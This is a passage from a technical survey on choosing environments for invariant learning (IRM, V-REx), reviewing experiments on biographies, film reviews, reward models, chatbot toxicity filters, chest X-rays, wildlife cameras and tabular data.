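Bias in Bios is a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender. The task was to tell two professions apart, one typical of men and one typical of women. In one training environment, 99% of people had the usual gender for their profession, compared with 80% in the other and none in the test set. Over ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM. The gain was larger for pairs with similar biographies (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar pairs (from 58.4% to 85.3%). This makes sense because gender is a more useful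 cue when little else in the text separates the professions. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to only 47.1%, which is still below chance.

Here too, they flipped 25% of the training labels to make gender competitive with each profession's vocabulary as a predictor. In another run with six professions, ERM scored 70.6% on the reversed test, far above chance (17%), and only about a quarter of its predictions followed the misleading gender cue. The gender shortcut is evidently weaker when the professions are easier to tell apart.

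The other experiment, ActorCorr, puts the names of two actors into film reviews. In 5% of the training reviews, a name replaced an actor already mentioned. "Morgan Freeman" went with favourable reviews and "Adam Sandler" with unfavourable ones, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The table gives test accuracy in percent for ERM and for IRM with a strong penalty (λ = 100):

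| Method | No name inserted | Name fits the label | Name misleads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 75.9 | 87.0 | 57.4 |
| IRM | 71.6 | 72.6 | 67.1 |

IRM's accuracy depends much less on the name, but it is 4.3 points lower on reviews without an inserted name. A weak penalty (λ = 10) raised overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%, but a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points on average, compared with 18.6 for ERM. No λ gave both the best accuracy and the least dependence on the names.

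The effect also differed between the classes, which the averages don't show. At λ = 100, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 14.8 points on unfavourable reviews and raised it by 5.1 points on favourable ones. In favourable reviews, the model had come to treat "Adam Sandler" as a mild sign of praise instead of ignoring the name. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the encoder's earlier training gave the two names associations of different strength, so that one penalty weight cannot suit both.

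In all of these results, the encoder, a small language model called DistilBERT, stayed frozen, and both methods trained only a linear layer on its 768 output numbers. This makes the comparison clean, but people who use language models usually train more than that. When Dranker and colleagues trained all the weights, IRM's advantage was 4.3 points with an artificial shortcut and at most 2.5 with a natural one. The frozen encoder may not be the whole explanation, since the studies differ in other ways too, but a flexible network has more ways to satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and tends to overfit when there are few environments.

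The more serious limit for anyone choosing environments is that the researchers knew the shortcut and built the split around it. They needed the gender of every person in the biographies to get shares of 99% and 80%. Someone with that information could instead balance the genders within each profession or use group DRO, and Grunenwald and colleagues did not compare IRM with either. Their experiments are good evidence that IRM can use a well-chosen split of text, but they don't show how to find one.

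### Training language models across sources

Peyrard and colleagues apply invariance to language modelling, where the label is a missing word and the input is the text around it. Their model has a shared body and a separate output head for each environment, and its prediction is the average over all heads. Training alternates between environments, each time updating only the shared body and that environment's head. This replaces the IRM penalty with a game between the environments. They cite a theorem that the equilibrium of this game is a solution of IRM.

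The sentence "[blank] is the best doctor" illustrates the aim. Existing models strongly prefer "he" for the blank. If "doctor" does not predict "he" in one of the environments, the association is unstable and training should remove it. In "[blank] is the best doctor, she is great!", the later "she" determines the missing pronoun in every environment, so training should keep that association.

They took a text collection and swapped all gendered words in part of it. Ordinary training should remove the association only if the original and swapped parts are about the same size, so that they balance. With the invariant method, a swapped part one tenth the size of the original worked as well as a full-sized one with ordinary training. In another test, one environment consisted of clean Wikipedia articles and the other of Wikipedia pages with their HTML code. The invariant method reduced DistilBERT's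 perplexity on clean text from 4.71 to 4.43. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per predicted word, so lower is better.

The environments in these two tests differed in one known respect, and the results were weaker when Peyrard and colleagues used natural sources. They trained on 11 sections of the Pile, a collection that includes film subtitles, scientific papers and comments from GitHub, and tested on the other 9. For DistilBERT, perplexity on the unseen sections fell from 31.5 to 30.3, and the average score on a set of standard language tasks rose only from 72.1 to 72.5. They conclude that these sections are not the best environments for those tasks.

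Some of the benefit comes from having several heads. Peyrard and colleagues also trained a version that ignores the environments by updating every head on every batch. Across all experiments, they estimate that this version beats ordinary training 72% of the time, compared with 74% for the invariant method. The invariant method beat the version without environments 63% of the time.

Peyrard and colleagues say that the environments must reflect assumptions about how the data arose, and that creating as many as possible would not help. They leave open how to choose the environments, and note that much larger models might behave differently.

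### Fine-tuning with rewritten problems

If no natural split of the data isolates the shortcut, one can write new environments that do. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, did this when training LLaMA-2-7B on worked solutions. They had a stronger model, GPT-4.5, extract the logical structure of each reasoning problem and rewrite the problem in four domains (mathematics, medicine, law and science), each of which served as an environment. Because the same problems occur in all four, the environments should differ in subject matter but not in logic.

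For each group of four versions, the method computes the gradients, which describe how each version would change the model's weights. If ḡ_d is the average gradient for weight d and V_d is its variance over the four versions, the update uses

$$\bar g_d\cdot e^{-\tau V_d}$$

where τ sets the strength of the effect. A weight on which the four versions agree changes as usual, and a weight on which they disagree strongly hardly changes. The assumption is that disagreement comes from the subject matter and agreement from the logic.

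On out-of-distribution problems from the ARB benchmark, ordinary fine-tuning scored 65.1%, IRM 69.1%, V-REx 69.8% and the new method 79.4%. Most of the gain comes from the rewritten data, since averaging the gradients of the four versions already gave 75.1%. Pairing unrelated problems instead of versions of the same one lowered the score by 5.8 points compared with the full method, presumably because differences in logic then also make the gradients conflict. The drop was exactly 5.8 points on each of three benchmarks, which is surprising when repeated runs vary by about half a point, so the precise figures may not be reliable.

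Rewriting makes it easier to keep the right relation constant. But because GPT-4.5 wrote all four versions, any verbal habit of that model is present in every environment, and comparing the environments can't reveal it. Letting versions of the same problem appear in both the training and the test data can also inflate test accuracy, which rose by about 10 points when Cheng and colleagues did this.

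Other recent work defines environments by the quality of the text. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) describes how to apply V-REx to models that answer questions using retrieved documents. The environments are retrieval conditions, such as ideal documents, the top search results and irrelevant documents. V-REx pushes the losses in these environments towards equality, but some of the difference is legitimate because a question is harder to answer from irrelevant documents. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) treats each type of error in wrong reasoning examples as an environment, to explain why training on varied mistakes helps a model in new domains. The type of error is a property of the text that the model learns to produce, so the split depends on the label. The explanation may still be right, but the split is not valid in the sense of Lin and colleagues.

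### Reward models

Developers often fine-tune a language model to maximize the score from a *reward model*, which learns from human comparisons. For a prompt x, an annotator prefers one response, y_good, to another, y_bad, and the reward model r minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{good}})-r(x,y_{\text{bad}})\big)$$

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If annotators usually pick the longer response, rewarding length lowers this loss.

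A small experiment in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) shows how a reward model trained on one source can learn a rule that fails on others. The task is to pick the odd one out of five foods, four of which belong to the same category. A reward model trained only on sets with four fruits can succeed by rewarding any food that is not a fruit. On other categories, such a model often did no better than the 20% accuracy expected from random guessing. Labelled sets from a second category would show that this rule fails. The paper's method instead used unlabelled examples from the new category and learned the intended rule.

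For real preference data, prompt type is a promising variable to split on. It is fixed before anyone compares the responses, and it may well change the value of length, since a long answer is more useful for an essay question than for simple arithmetic. Splitting by annotator group could expose tastes specific to one group, but it is valid only if all groups apply the same standard. Splitting by whether the longer response won would expose length perfectly, but it uses the label and would also make completeness look unstable, because complete answers tend to be long.

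Several recent methods try to separate preferences from shortcuts inside the model's representation. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) identifies the hidden variables that reflect real preferences, then trains the reward model on them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) has a similar aim and gives length and style as examples of shortcuts. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies a stress test like that of Veitch and colleagues and finds that rewording a response without changing its meaning can reverse a reward model's preference.

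Invariance can also be applied at the next stage, when the language model learns from the reward model's scores. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used a classifier to divide the responses into two groups whose average rewards differed as much as possible, and trained the language model to do well while keeping that difference small. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model won 40.4% of comparisons with standard training on harmful prompts and lost 25.9%. Without the invariance term, it won 31.1% and lost 30.1%. One of the inferred groups turned out to be easy and the other difficult. The method does not change the reward model, so if the reward model overvalues length in both groups, making the rewards more equal does not correct this.

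## A case in text: toxicity filters for language-model output

A company can keep its chatbot from insulting people by filtering what it writes. The language model produces several responses, a classifier scores each one for toxicity, and the user sees one that the classifier accepts. A classifier trained on website comments then has to judge a different kind of text. In *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) treat this as a problem for invariance learning and work through it from choosing environments to testing on generated text. (They are not the Zheng and colleagues who worked on group invariant learning.) Their classifier was BERT and their language model was GPT-3, both now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current filters, but the problems with splitting the data into environments do not depend on the age of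 the models.

### Each prompt as an environment

Let p_h(x) be the distribution of texts that the model may write in response to a prompt h, which can include the whole conversation so far. Let y be 1 for a toxic text, meaning a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one, and 0 otherwise. A perfect filter would pass texts in proportion to

$$p_h(x)\;p^*(y=0\mid x)$$

where p* is the true probability of the label given the text. A real filter replaces p* with the classifier's estimate. Where the estimate of toxicity is too low, abuse gets through, and where it is too high, the filter discards harmless text.

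Zheng and colleagues illustrate this problem with grammar. On an internet forum, abusive posts may contain more grammatical mistakes than civil ones. A language model makes few such mistakes, so a filter that relies on them will miss the model's abusive text. Because each prompt has its own p_h, Zheng and colleagues treat every prompt as a new environment and look for a classifier that is invariant across environments. They assume that environments differ only in the distribution of texts, so p*(y|x) is the same in all of them.

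### Two ways to form environments

The training environments have to come from existing comments. One option is to split on recorded information, such as the platform, as in the earlier example with two websites. For data without a suitable record, Zheng and colleagues propose EVIAN (short for "Environments via Negativa"):

1. Corrupt every text so as to destroy the true relation between text and label but keep a shortcut.
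2. Train a simple classifier to predict the label from the corrupted text.
3. Sort the original texts by these predictions and cut them into groups of equal size, which become the environments.

If the corruption works, the classifier in step 2 can learn only shortcuts, so texts with similar predictions should contain similar shortcuts. EIIL groups examples by whether such a model predicted the label correctly, while EVIAN groups them by the prediction itself.

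Zheng and colleagues suggest two corruptions. The first scrambles the words, on the assumption that toxicity depends on their order. For example, "We shouldn't respect" a group of people is an insult, but "Shouldn't we respect" the same group is not. The second discards the text and predicts the label from metadata, such as the commenter's identity.

### A special token and grammar mistakes

The training data came from CivilComments, a dataset of comments from an online news platform. Two tests with artificial shortcuts compared ERM with V-REx. Both tests used balanced classes and flipped 25% of the labels to encourage the models to rely on the shortcut.

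In the first test, a special token in front of each comment matched the label 90% of the time in one environment and 99% in the other. All the classifiers got worse as the token's correlation with the label moved away from its training value, but those trained with a stronger V-REx penalty declined less. When the test data resembled the training data, the strength of the penalty made less difference.

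For the second test, GPT-3 rewrote the toxic training comments to add grammar mistakes. The rewritten comments averaged 6.1 mistakes, and the others averaged 1.8. In the test data, GPT-3 rewrote the non-toxic comments instead, which reversed the pattern. Zheng and colleagues counted the mistakes with a grammar checker and split the training data at the median number of mistakes. F1 in the table combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 1.

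| Environments | Penalty weight β | Test accuracy (%) | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ERM) | – | 6 | 0.05 |
| Random | 100 | 8 | 0.05 |
| By number of mistakes | 10 | 9 | 0.10 |
| By number of mistakes | 20 | 12 | 0.17 |
| By number of mistakes | 50 | 12 | 0.10 |
| By number of mistakes | 100 | 16 | 0.21 |

The best classifier was right 16% of the time. This was more than double the accuracy of ERM but far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the classifier still relied mainly on the mistakes.

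Zheng and colleagues do not ask whether the split itself caused this, but a calculation with invented numbers suggests that it did. Suppose half the comments are toxic, the number of mistakes (many or few) agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the meaning agrees with it 75% of the time, independently. Splitting by the number of mistakes gives:

| | Many mistakes | Few mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
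| Share toxic when the meaning suggests it | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Errors of a rule that uses only meaning | 25% | 25% |
| Errors of a rule that uses only mistakes | 10% | 10% |

V-REx penalizes differences in loss between environments. The rule that uses mistakes has the same loss in both, so it incurs no penalty, and it has a lower loss than the rule that uses meaning. IRM would do no better, because all comments with many mistakes are in one environment. It therefore cannot compare what many mistakes indicate across environments, while meaning looks very unstable (0.96 against 0.25). The real counts do not fit this pattern exactly, which may be why a strong penalty still helped a little. To expose the shortcut, the environments would have to differ in how strongly mistakes correlate with toxicity, as they did in the token experiment.

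### Tests on text written by GPT-3

For the remaining tests, Zheng and colleagues trained on ordinary CivilComments data, without adding a shortcut, and tested on two sets of text from GPT-3, of about 1,000 examples each. For the first, RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-3 continued sentences from the web. For the second, which they call "personification", it wrote what a member of some profession, such as a librarian or a plumber, might say in a heated conversation about politics, sports, religion or relationships. The prompts asked for either a controversial or a hateful statement. Three crowdworkers judged each text, and the majority decided its label.

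They split the training comments in five ways: by date, by the number of identity groups that a comment mentions, by each version of EVIAN, and at random. They combined each split with V-REx, MMD and CORAL, and chose the penalty weight β in two ways. The first used only training data. They cut the comments into thirds along the splitting variable, trained on the outer thirds and validated on the middle one. The second used half of the labelled GPT-3 texts for validation and the other half for the test. The table gives the V-REx results on the personification set, averaged over five runs:

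| Environments | Loss, β from training data | Loss, β from GPT-3 texts | F1, β from training data | F1, β from GPT-3 texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ERM) | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Random | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Identity mentions | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Date | 1.02 | 1.07 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| EVIAN, scrambled words | 1.08 | 1.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| EVIAN, metadata | 1.01 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

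When they chose β on training data, Zheng and colleagues found that no method significantly outperformed ERM with any split on either set. They do not find this surprising, since news comments differ so much from the generated text. The validation task was also easy, because the middle third lies between the two thirds used for training.

With GPT-3 texts for validation, V-REx with the metadata split reduced the loss on the personification set from 1.02 to 0.69, a reduction reported as significant. No significant gain was found on RealToxicityPrompts, where all losses were between 0.61 and 0.68 under both ways of choosing β.

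### Better detection or lower confidence?

A loss of 0.69 is no better than that of a filter that gave every text a 50% chance of being toxic, which would be ln 2, or about 0.69. ERM's loss was higher, at 1.02, because its classifier was often confident and wrong. The metadata split probably made the classifier less confident without making it much better at recognizing abuse. Its F1 was 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.11 across runs. Flagging every text would give a higher F1 if more than about 10% of the texts were toxic. Zheng and colleagues report loss instead of accuracy because accuracy was similar across settings.

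V-REx can reduce confidence in this way whenever the environments contain different shares of toxic comments. Suppose 5% of comments are toxic in one environment and 20% in the other. A classifier that predicts only these shares has a loss of 0.20 in the first and 0.50 in the second, because the second is harder to predict. V-REx can shrink this difference by making the classifier less confident about the easy comments. This explanation is not in the paper, but it fits most of the results. Random splits leave the toxic share equal and splits by date probably change it little, and neither reduced the loss. Splits by identity mentions and by the toxicity predicted from metadata should change it more, and both reduced the loss at β = 10. The explanation does not fit the split on scrambled words, which also sorts comments by predicted toxicity but raised the loss to 1.11 at the same β. The identity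 split may also have improved detection somewhat, since its F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.22 with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04.

Lower confidence is still useful if the filter's scores feed into other decisions. But choosing β this way requires labelled samples of the text to be filtered, and an analyst who has them can also train on them. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports how much training on such samples helps with a related task, recognizing users' toxic requests to a chatbot. A RoBERTa classifier had an F1 of 0.28 when trained on Jigsaw's online comments and 0.72 when trained on about 5,000 requests to the chatbot.

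Newer classifiers have the same trouble with unfamiliar text. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that detectors built on the internal states of recent language models did worse on data sets left out of training, and that standard remedies did not close the gap. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, which describes a competition entry, reports that a trained safety classifier scored 0.834 in validation and 0.448 in the test. A system built partly on two simpler questions did better, at 0.66. The questions were whether the request was harmful and whether the response contained a refusal.

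*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) attributes the drop to validating on data from the same source as the training data, which favours features that fail after a shift.

### Is the label fixed once the text is known?

Zheng and colleagues assume that p*(y|x) never changes, so only the mix of texts differs between environments. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues proved in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) that under this kind of change, called covariate shift, ERM and IRM arrive at the same predictor with unlimited data. With limited data, neither has a clear advantage. The two methods arrive at different predictors when the input contains effects of the label, or features that share a hidden cause with it. If the assumption held exactly, this theory would predict the mostly negative results on GPT-3 text. It does not rule out gains in practice, because a limited set of news comments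 leaves much about generated text undetermined.

The special-token experiment, where invariance did help, breaks the assumption because the token is an effect of the label and part of the text that the classifier reads. Wording that suggests toxicity is right 75% of the time after the flips. If the token follows the altered label, as the colour does in Colored MNIST, a comment with such wording and the "non-toxic" token is toxic with probability 0.25 in the first environment and 0.03 in the second. V-REx's success in this experiment is therefore no evidence that it helps under the conditions that Zheng and colleagues assume for real prompts.

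The assumption is also doubtful for human judgments. The crowdworkers who rated RealToxicityPrompts judged each continuation in light of its prompt. According to their instructions, the words "in nice houses" are toxic if they complete a claim that poor people don't deserve to live there. So if x doesn't include the prompt, the same continuation can have two labels. Agreement among crowdworkers was only 0.36 for this set, compared with 0.72 for the personification set, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

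Automated labels have also changed over time. Zheng and colleagues used the human labels for the evaluation, but they also scored the texts with Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google that closes at the end of 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe how a later version of the classifier changed the labels of about 10,000 of the RealToxicityPrompts from toxic to non-toxic.

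### Does grouping by a predicted label give a valid split?

EVIAN depends on its first step leaving only shortcuts. Neither corruption does this, according to an analysis that goes beyond what Zheng and colleagues discuss.

They argue that a link between a commenter's identity and toxicity must be spurious because it does not involve the text. But some people write more insults than others, and those insults make their comments toxic, so the link does involve the text. The metadata in their experiments were actually annotations of the comments' content, recording which identity groups a comment mentions and whether it is sexually explicit. Explicit language may be the reason a reader finds a comment toxic.

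Scrambling has a similar weakness, because a word like "idiot" is rude wherever it appears in a sentence. The scrambled version of EVIAN predicts toxicity from which of 1,000 common words a comment contains, so it is in effect a simple toxicity classifier. This split had a higher loss than a random split in 11 of 12 comparisons across all methods, both test sets and both ways of choosing β, though most of the differences were small.

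Condition 1 of Lin and colleagues requires that the environment give no further information about the label once the features to keep are known. Their proof that splits on input and label together are invalid does not apply to EVIAN, which uses the labels only to fit the classifier in step 2 and then splits on the text or metadata alone. EVIAN's split meets Condition 1 if the features that survive the corruption predict the label only because they accompany the features to keep, but not if they carry information of their own about the label, as the inserted grammar mistakes do. An analyst would need to know the features to keep to tell which case holds.

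Even a valid EVIAN split may reveal little about the shortcut. All texts with the same predicted toxicity fall in the same environment, just as all comments with many mistakes did, so there is no second environment in which to check how that level of the shortcut relates to the label. EIIL avoids this problem, but only by using the label to form the environments.

### Environments that vary the link with demographic mentions

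Adragna, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, had earlier built environments from the same collection, CivilComments, in a more promising way. About 28% of its comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with about 11% overall, so a classifier may learn to penalize the mention itself. Zheng and colleagues divided comments by how many groups they mention, whereas Adragna and colleagues varied how strongly the mention of one group was correlated with toxicity. Mention and toxicity were both present or both absent in 80% of comments in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment, and half of the comments in each environment were toxic.

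They used a pre-trained language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers, then fitted a logistic regression, a much simpler classifier than current ones. The last two columns of the table show how far the rates of false alarms and missed toxic comments differ, on average, between comments that mention the group and those that do not. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Group mentioned | ERM, test accuracy | IRM, test accuracy | ERM, gap in error rates | IRM, gap in error rates |
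| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black people | 48.2 | 58.1 | 49.6 | 29.8 |
| Muslims | 48.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ people | 55.7 | 60.5 | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse people | 63.0 | 62.5 | 26.9 | 25.0 |

IRM was more accurate and fairer than ERM for three of the four groups, but lost about 4 to 6 points of accuracy on data like the training data. Adding an explicit marker for the group to the input lowered ERM's test accuracy by 8 to 16 points and IRM's by 2 to 6, which supports the view that IRM relied less on the mention of the group. But IRM's accuracy was still far below the 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimate for a classifier that ignores the mention completely. They also chose the training settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, so these results, like Zheng and colleagues' best result, depend on data that an analyst may not have.

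Adragna and colleagues concluded that IRM had probably learned to use the length of the comment. They represented each comment by either the sum of its word vectors, which grows with length, or their mean, which does not. IRM scored 62.3% in the test with the sum, but 50.0% with the mean, no better than guessing. ERM scored 12.0% with the mean, about what a classifier using only the group marker would score.

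The conclusion is plausible but uncertain. A mean is also a much smaller vector than a sum, so a regression that penalizes large weights may have failed to use it for that reason alone. Multiplying all the means by one constant would test this. If length was the cue, it was stable across both environments only because both came from the same comment collection. Adragna and colleagues warn that length would help less on Twitter, which limits the length of posts. It would also help little with the GPT-3 texts of Zheng and colleagues, none of which was longer than 50 tokens.

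## Environments in medicine, images and tables

Hospitals, cameras and states are convenient environments because someone has usually recorded them. How well they work depends on the kind of data. Medical images contain traces of the hospital that made them, and moving a wildlife camera changes several things at once. Tables have named columns, so an analyst can argue about which are causes.

### Training on a second hospital

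In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether chest X-ray models improve when trained on data from a second hospital. They used four public collections of 100,000 to 243,000 images each and treated each collection as one hospital. There were nine yes-or-no labels: seven diseases, "any of these diseases" and "no finding". For each label and each of the 12 ordered pairs of hospitals, they trained one network on images from the first hospital and another on images from both, then tested both networks on new images from both hospitals. This gave 108 comparisons.

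Compton and colleagues scored each network by its accuracy in the worst of four groups: patients with and without the condition at each hospital. Adding images from the second hospital lowered this score in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). This is surprising because half of the test groups came from that hospital, so the added images made the training data more like the test data. When the researchers kept the total number of training images fixed, adding the second hospital lowered the score in 51% of comparisons.

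They attribute this to differences in disease rates between hospitals. For example, 26% of the images in one collection show edema, compared with 1.2% in another. A network that can identify where an image was taken can use the hospital as evidence about the disease, and hospitals are very easy to identify. Given only the central 8 × 8 pixels of an image, a network could distinguish two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy, and could identify the exact collection 73% of the time. Networks trained only to recognize diseases also encoded the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals that were not in their training data.

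### How pooling creates a shortcut

Pooling data from two hospitals can create this shortcut even if neither hospital's data contains it. In an invented example, hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 images, and 60% of A's patients and 10% of B's are ill. At both hospitals, a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. The scanner leaves a bright corner on every image from A and none from B, so the corner is useless for diagnosis within either hospital. In the pooled data, however, 600 of the 1,000 images with a bright corner come from ill patients, compared with 100 of the 1,000 without one.

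| Probability of illness | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the shadow | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Without the shadow | 0.27 | 0.03 |

A network trained only on A learns to predict illness when it sees the shadow. A network trained on both hospitals can do better on average by also using the corner. Since no probability for B exceeds 0.5, it then predicts that everyone at B is healthy. The table compares the accuracy of the two rules, in percent:

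| Rule | Ill, A | Healthy, A | Ill, B | Healthy, B | All images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow only | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Shadow and corner | 80 | 80 | 0 | 100 | 85 |

Overall accuracy rises by five points, but the network misses every ill patient at hospital B. The corner is a non-causal cue that is unwanted for those patients, though it is stable as long as the model is used only at these two hospitals with the same mix of patients.

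Treating the hospitals as environments and applying IRM would not solve this. The rule that uses both shadow and corner gives the correct probabilities in each hospital, so no classifier on the same features does better in either, and it satisfies IRM's constraint. The shadow alone fails the constraint, because a patient with the shadow is ill with probability 0.86 at A and 0.31 at B. IRM would therefore keep the shortcut and reject the shadow-only rule, which works equally well for all four groups. This is again the problem of label shift in anti-causal tasks, made worse by a cue that reveals the environment. The same remedy works here, because giving ill and healthy patients equal weight within each hospital also makes the corner useless.

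The changes in group accuracy in the real experiments fit this explanation. In 37 of the 47 cases where the second hospital did harm, accuracy rose for patients the hospital cue classifies correctly and fell for the others. In 44 of the 47, the worst group was one that the cue misclassifies.

A simpler mechanism may also contribute. Adding a hospital with few ill patients lowers the overall disease rate in training, so the network tends to predict illness less often at every hospital, whether or not it can tell the hospitals apart. Compton and colleagues also found that, for most diseases, adding the second hospital did more harm the lower its disease rate was relative to the first, which would fit this mechanism. But this mechanism should raise accuracy for healthy patients at both hospitals, so it does not easily explain the 37 cases.

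### Pneumonia and enlarged hearts

The effect of a second hospital varied greatly between diseases. It almost always helped with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but rarely with pneumonia, where it often did considerable harm. Differences in disease rates cannot explain this contrast, because both rates vary widely. The figures are percentages of images:

| Collection | Pneumonia | Cardiomegaly |
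| --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC | 6.82 | 17.05 |
| CheXpert | 2.43 | 12.38 |
| NIH | 1.31 | 2.51 |
| PadChest | 4.84 | 9.15 |

Compton and colleagues suggest that cardiomegaly is easier to see, so the network relies less on the hospital cue. The median worst-group accuracy was 36% for cardiomegaly and 16% for pneumonia. Both are poor, but the difference fits this explanation. The invented example also shows that a shortcut matters most when the evidence the model should use is weak. If the shadow appeared in 99% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones, it would indicate illness with probability 0.99 at A and 0.92 at B, so knowing the hospital would change no diagnosis.

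They also mention that the collections may have labelled diseases differently. If so, the hospitals would not be a valid split for those diseases, and no weighting of the images would fix that.

### Balancing the disease rates

The researchers then removed images, mostly of patients without the disease, from the hospital with the lower disease rate until both hospitals had the same rate. In the invented example, this means discarding about 833 of B's 1,000 images. Balancing helped in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had made the result worse, but the balanced pair beat the single hospital in only 33 of those. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the other 61 comparisons, probably because it discards so much data.

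Besides losing data, balancing can leave hospital and disease dependent once the image is known, even though it makes them independent overall. For instance, a grey patch might come from pneumonia or from an old scanner, so evidence that the scanner was old makes pneumonia less likely. The model's predictions then still depend on what each hospital's artifacts look like. According to theory that Compton and colleagues cite, this happens when the image does not fully reveal the hospital. Consistent with this, balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the networks trained on that label encoded the hospital slightly less well than the others (93% against 99%).

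The success of balancing also does not prove that the hospital cue caused the problem. Removing healthy patients raises the overall disease rate in training, which should make a network predict illness more often even if it cannot recognize hospitals.

### Wildlife cameras

A fixed wildlife camera is a natural environment for photographs, since its location is known and its background hardly changes. Fast Forward Labs' *Scene*, an online demonstration of IRM, uses three of the 143 cameras in the iWildCam collection. The task is to tell coyotes from raccoons. Two cameras served as training environments and the third as the test:

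| Camera | Images | Coyotes | Raccoons | Share of coyotes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training 1 | 858 | 582 | 276 | 68% |
| Training 2 | 753 | 512 | 241 | 68% |
| Test | 522 | 144 | 378 | 28% |

ERM and IRM had nearly the same accuracy on the training images. At the test camera, ERM scored 36% and IRM 79%. Given the last column, this gap is not clear evidence that cameras work well as environments. Always answering "coyote" would score 28% at that camera, not far below ERM, and always answering "raccoon" would score 72%, not far below IRM. Without separate accuracies for the two species, we cannot tell how much of IRM's lead comes from recognizing animals and how much from answering "raccoon" more often.

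It is also unclear which shortcut IRM could have removed. The share of coyotes is the same at both training cameras, so the fixed background does not help predict the species in the pooled data. In the hospital example, the traces helped predict disease because its rate differed between hospitals. Lighting is a more plausible shortcut. The time of day varies within each camera's pictures, and if coyotes pass in daylight more often than raccoons do, a bright picture is evidence of a coyote. Two cameras can expose this shortcut only if the link between light and species differs between them, and the demonstration includes no information on whether it does.

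Fast Forward Labs tried to see which parts of each image the models were using by masking regions and recording how the predictions changed. In some images, the important regions for IRM included the animal's body, while those for ERM did not. But they found no consistent pattern over the whole set, and say either the models or the masking technique could be responsible.

Scenery, lighting and the mix of species all change together from one camera location to another, so a model's failure at a new camera does not reveal which change caused it. The experiment by Beery and colleagues in the American Southwest makes the cause easier to identify, because species proportions were similar at the old and new locations. An analyst with 143 cameras could imitate this by sampling each species equally from each camera and by treating day and night at one camera as separate environments. Using many cameras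 would also help, because according to Rosenfeld and colleagues' analysis of linear models, two environments are enough to handle only one spurious feature.

Differences in species mix threaten validity less here than differences in disease rate do for X-rays, because the animal's shape in a clear photograph is almost enough to identify the species, as the 99% shadow was almost enough to establish the diagnosis. Blurred night pictures are more like the pneumonia case, since information about which species is common at that camera helps a model more.

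### Causal features against all features in tables

With tables, one can skip the invariance method and select the causes by hand. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks about health, work, education, benefits and voting. Each task has training data from some environments and a test environment that differs from them. They sorted the columns of each table using published research and, for some medical tasks, expert advice:

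- *Causal* features almost certainly influence the label, and the reverse is hard to argue.
- *Arguably causal* features include these and any others that plausibly influence the label.
- *Anti-causal* features are almost certainly effects of the label.

For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, since a diagnosis can change both. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal. The researchers trained many kinds of model on each set of features, about 42,000 models in all, and selected among them using validation data from the training environments.

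Models with all the features had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both training and test environments in all 16 tasks. The larger set of arguably causal features also gave better accuracy than the strictly causal set in every task. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label. In all five tasks that had anti-causal features (effects of the label), adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the test environment.

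The causal models were weaker everywhere, and they did not generally lose less accuracy when the environment changed. The drop was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks. It was smaller with the causal features only for hospital mortality, because the model there predicted the majority label for everyone.

Methods that look for invariance automatically did no better. IRM, V-REx and three related methods need at least two training environments, which eight tasks had. None of these methods beat an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its results.

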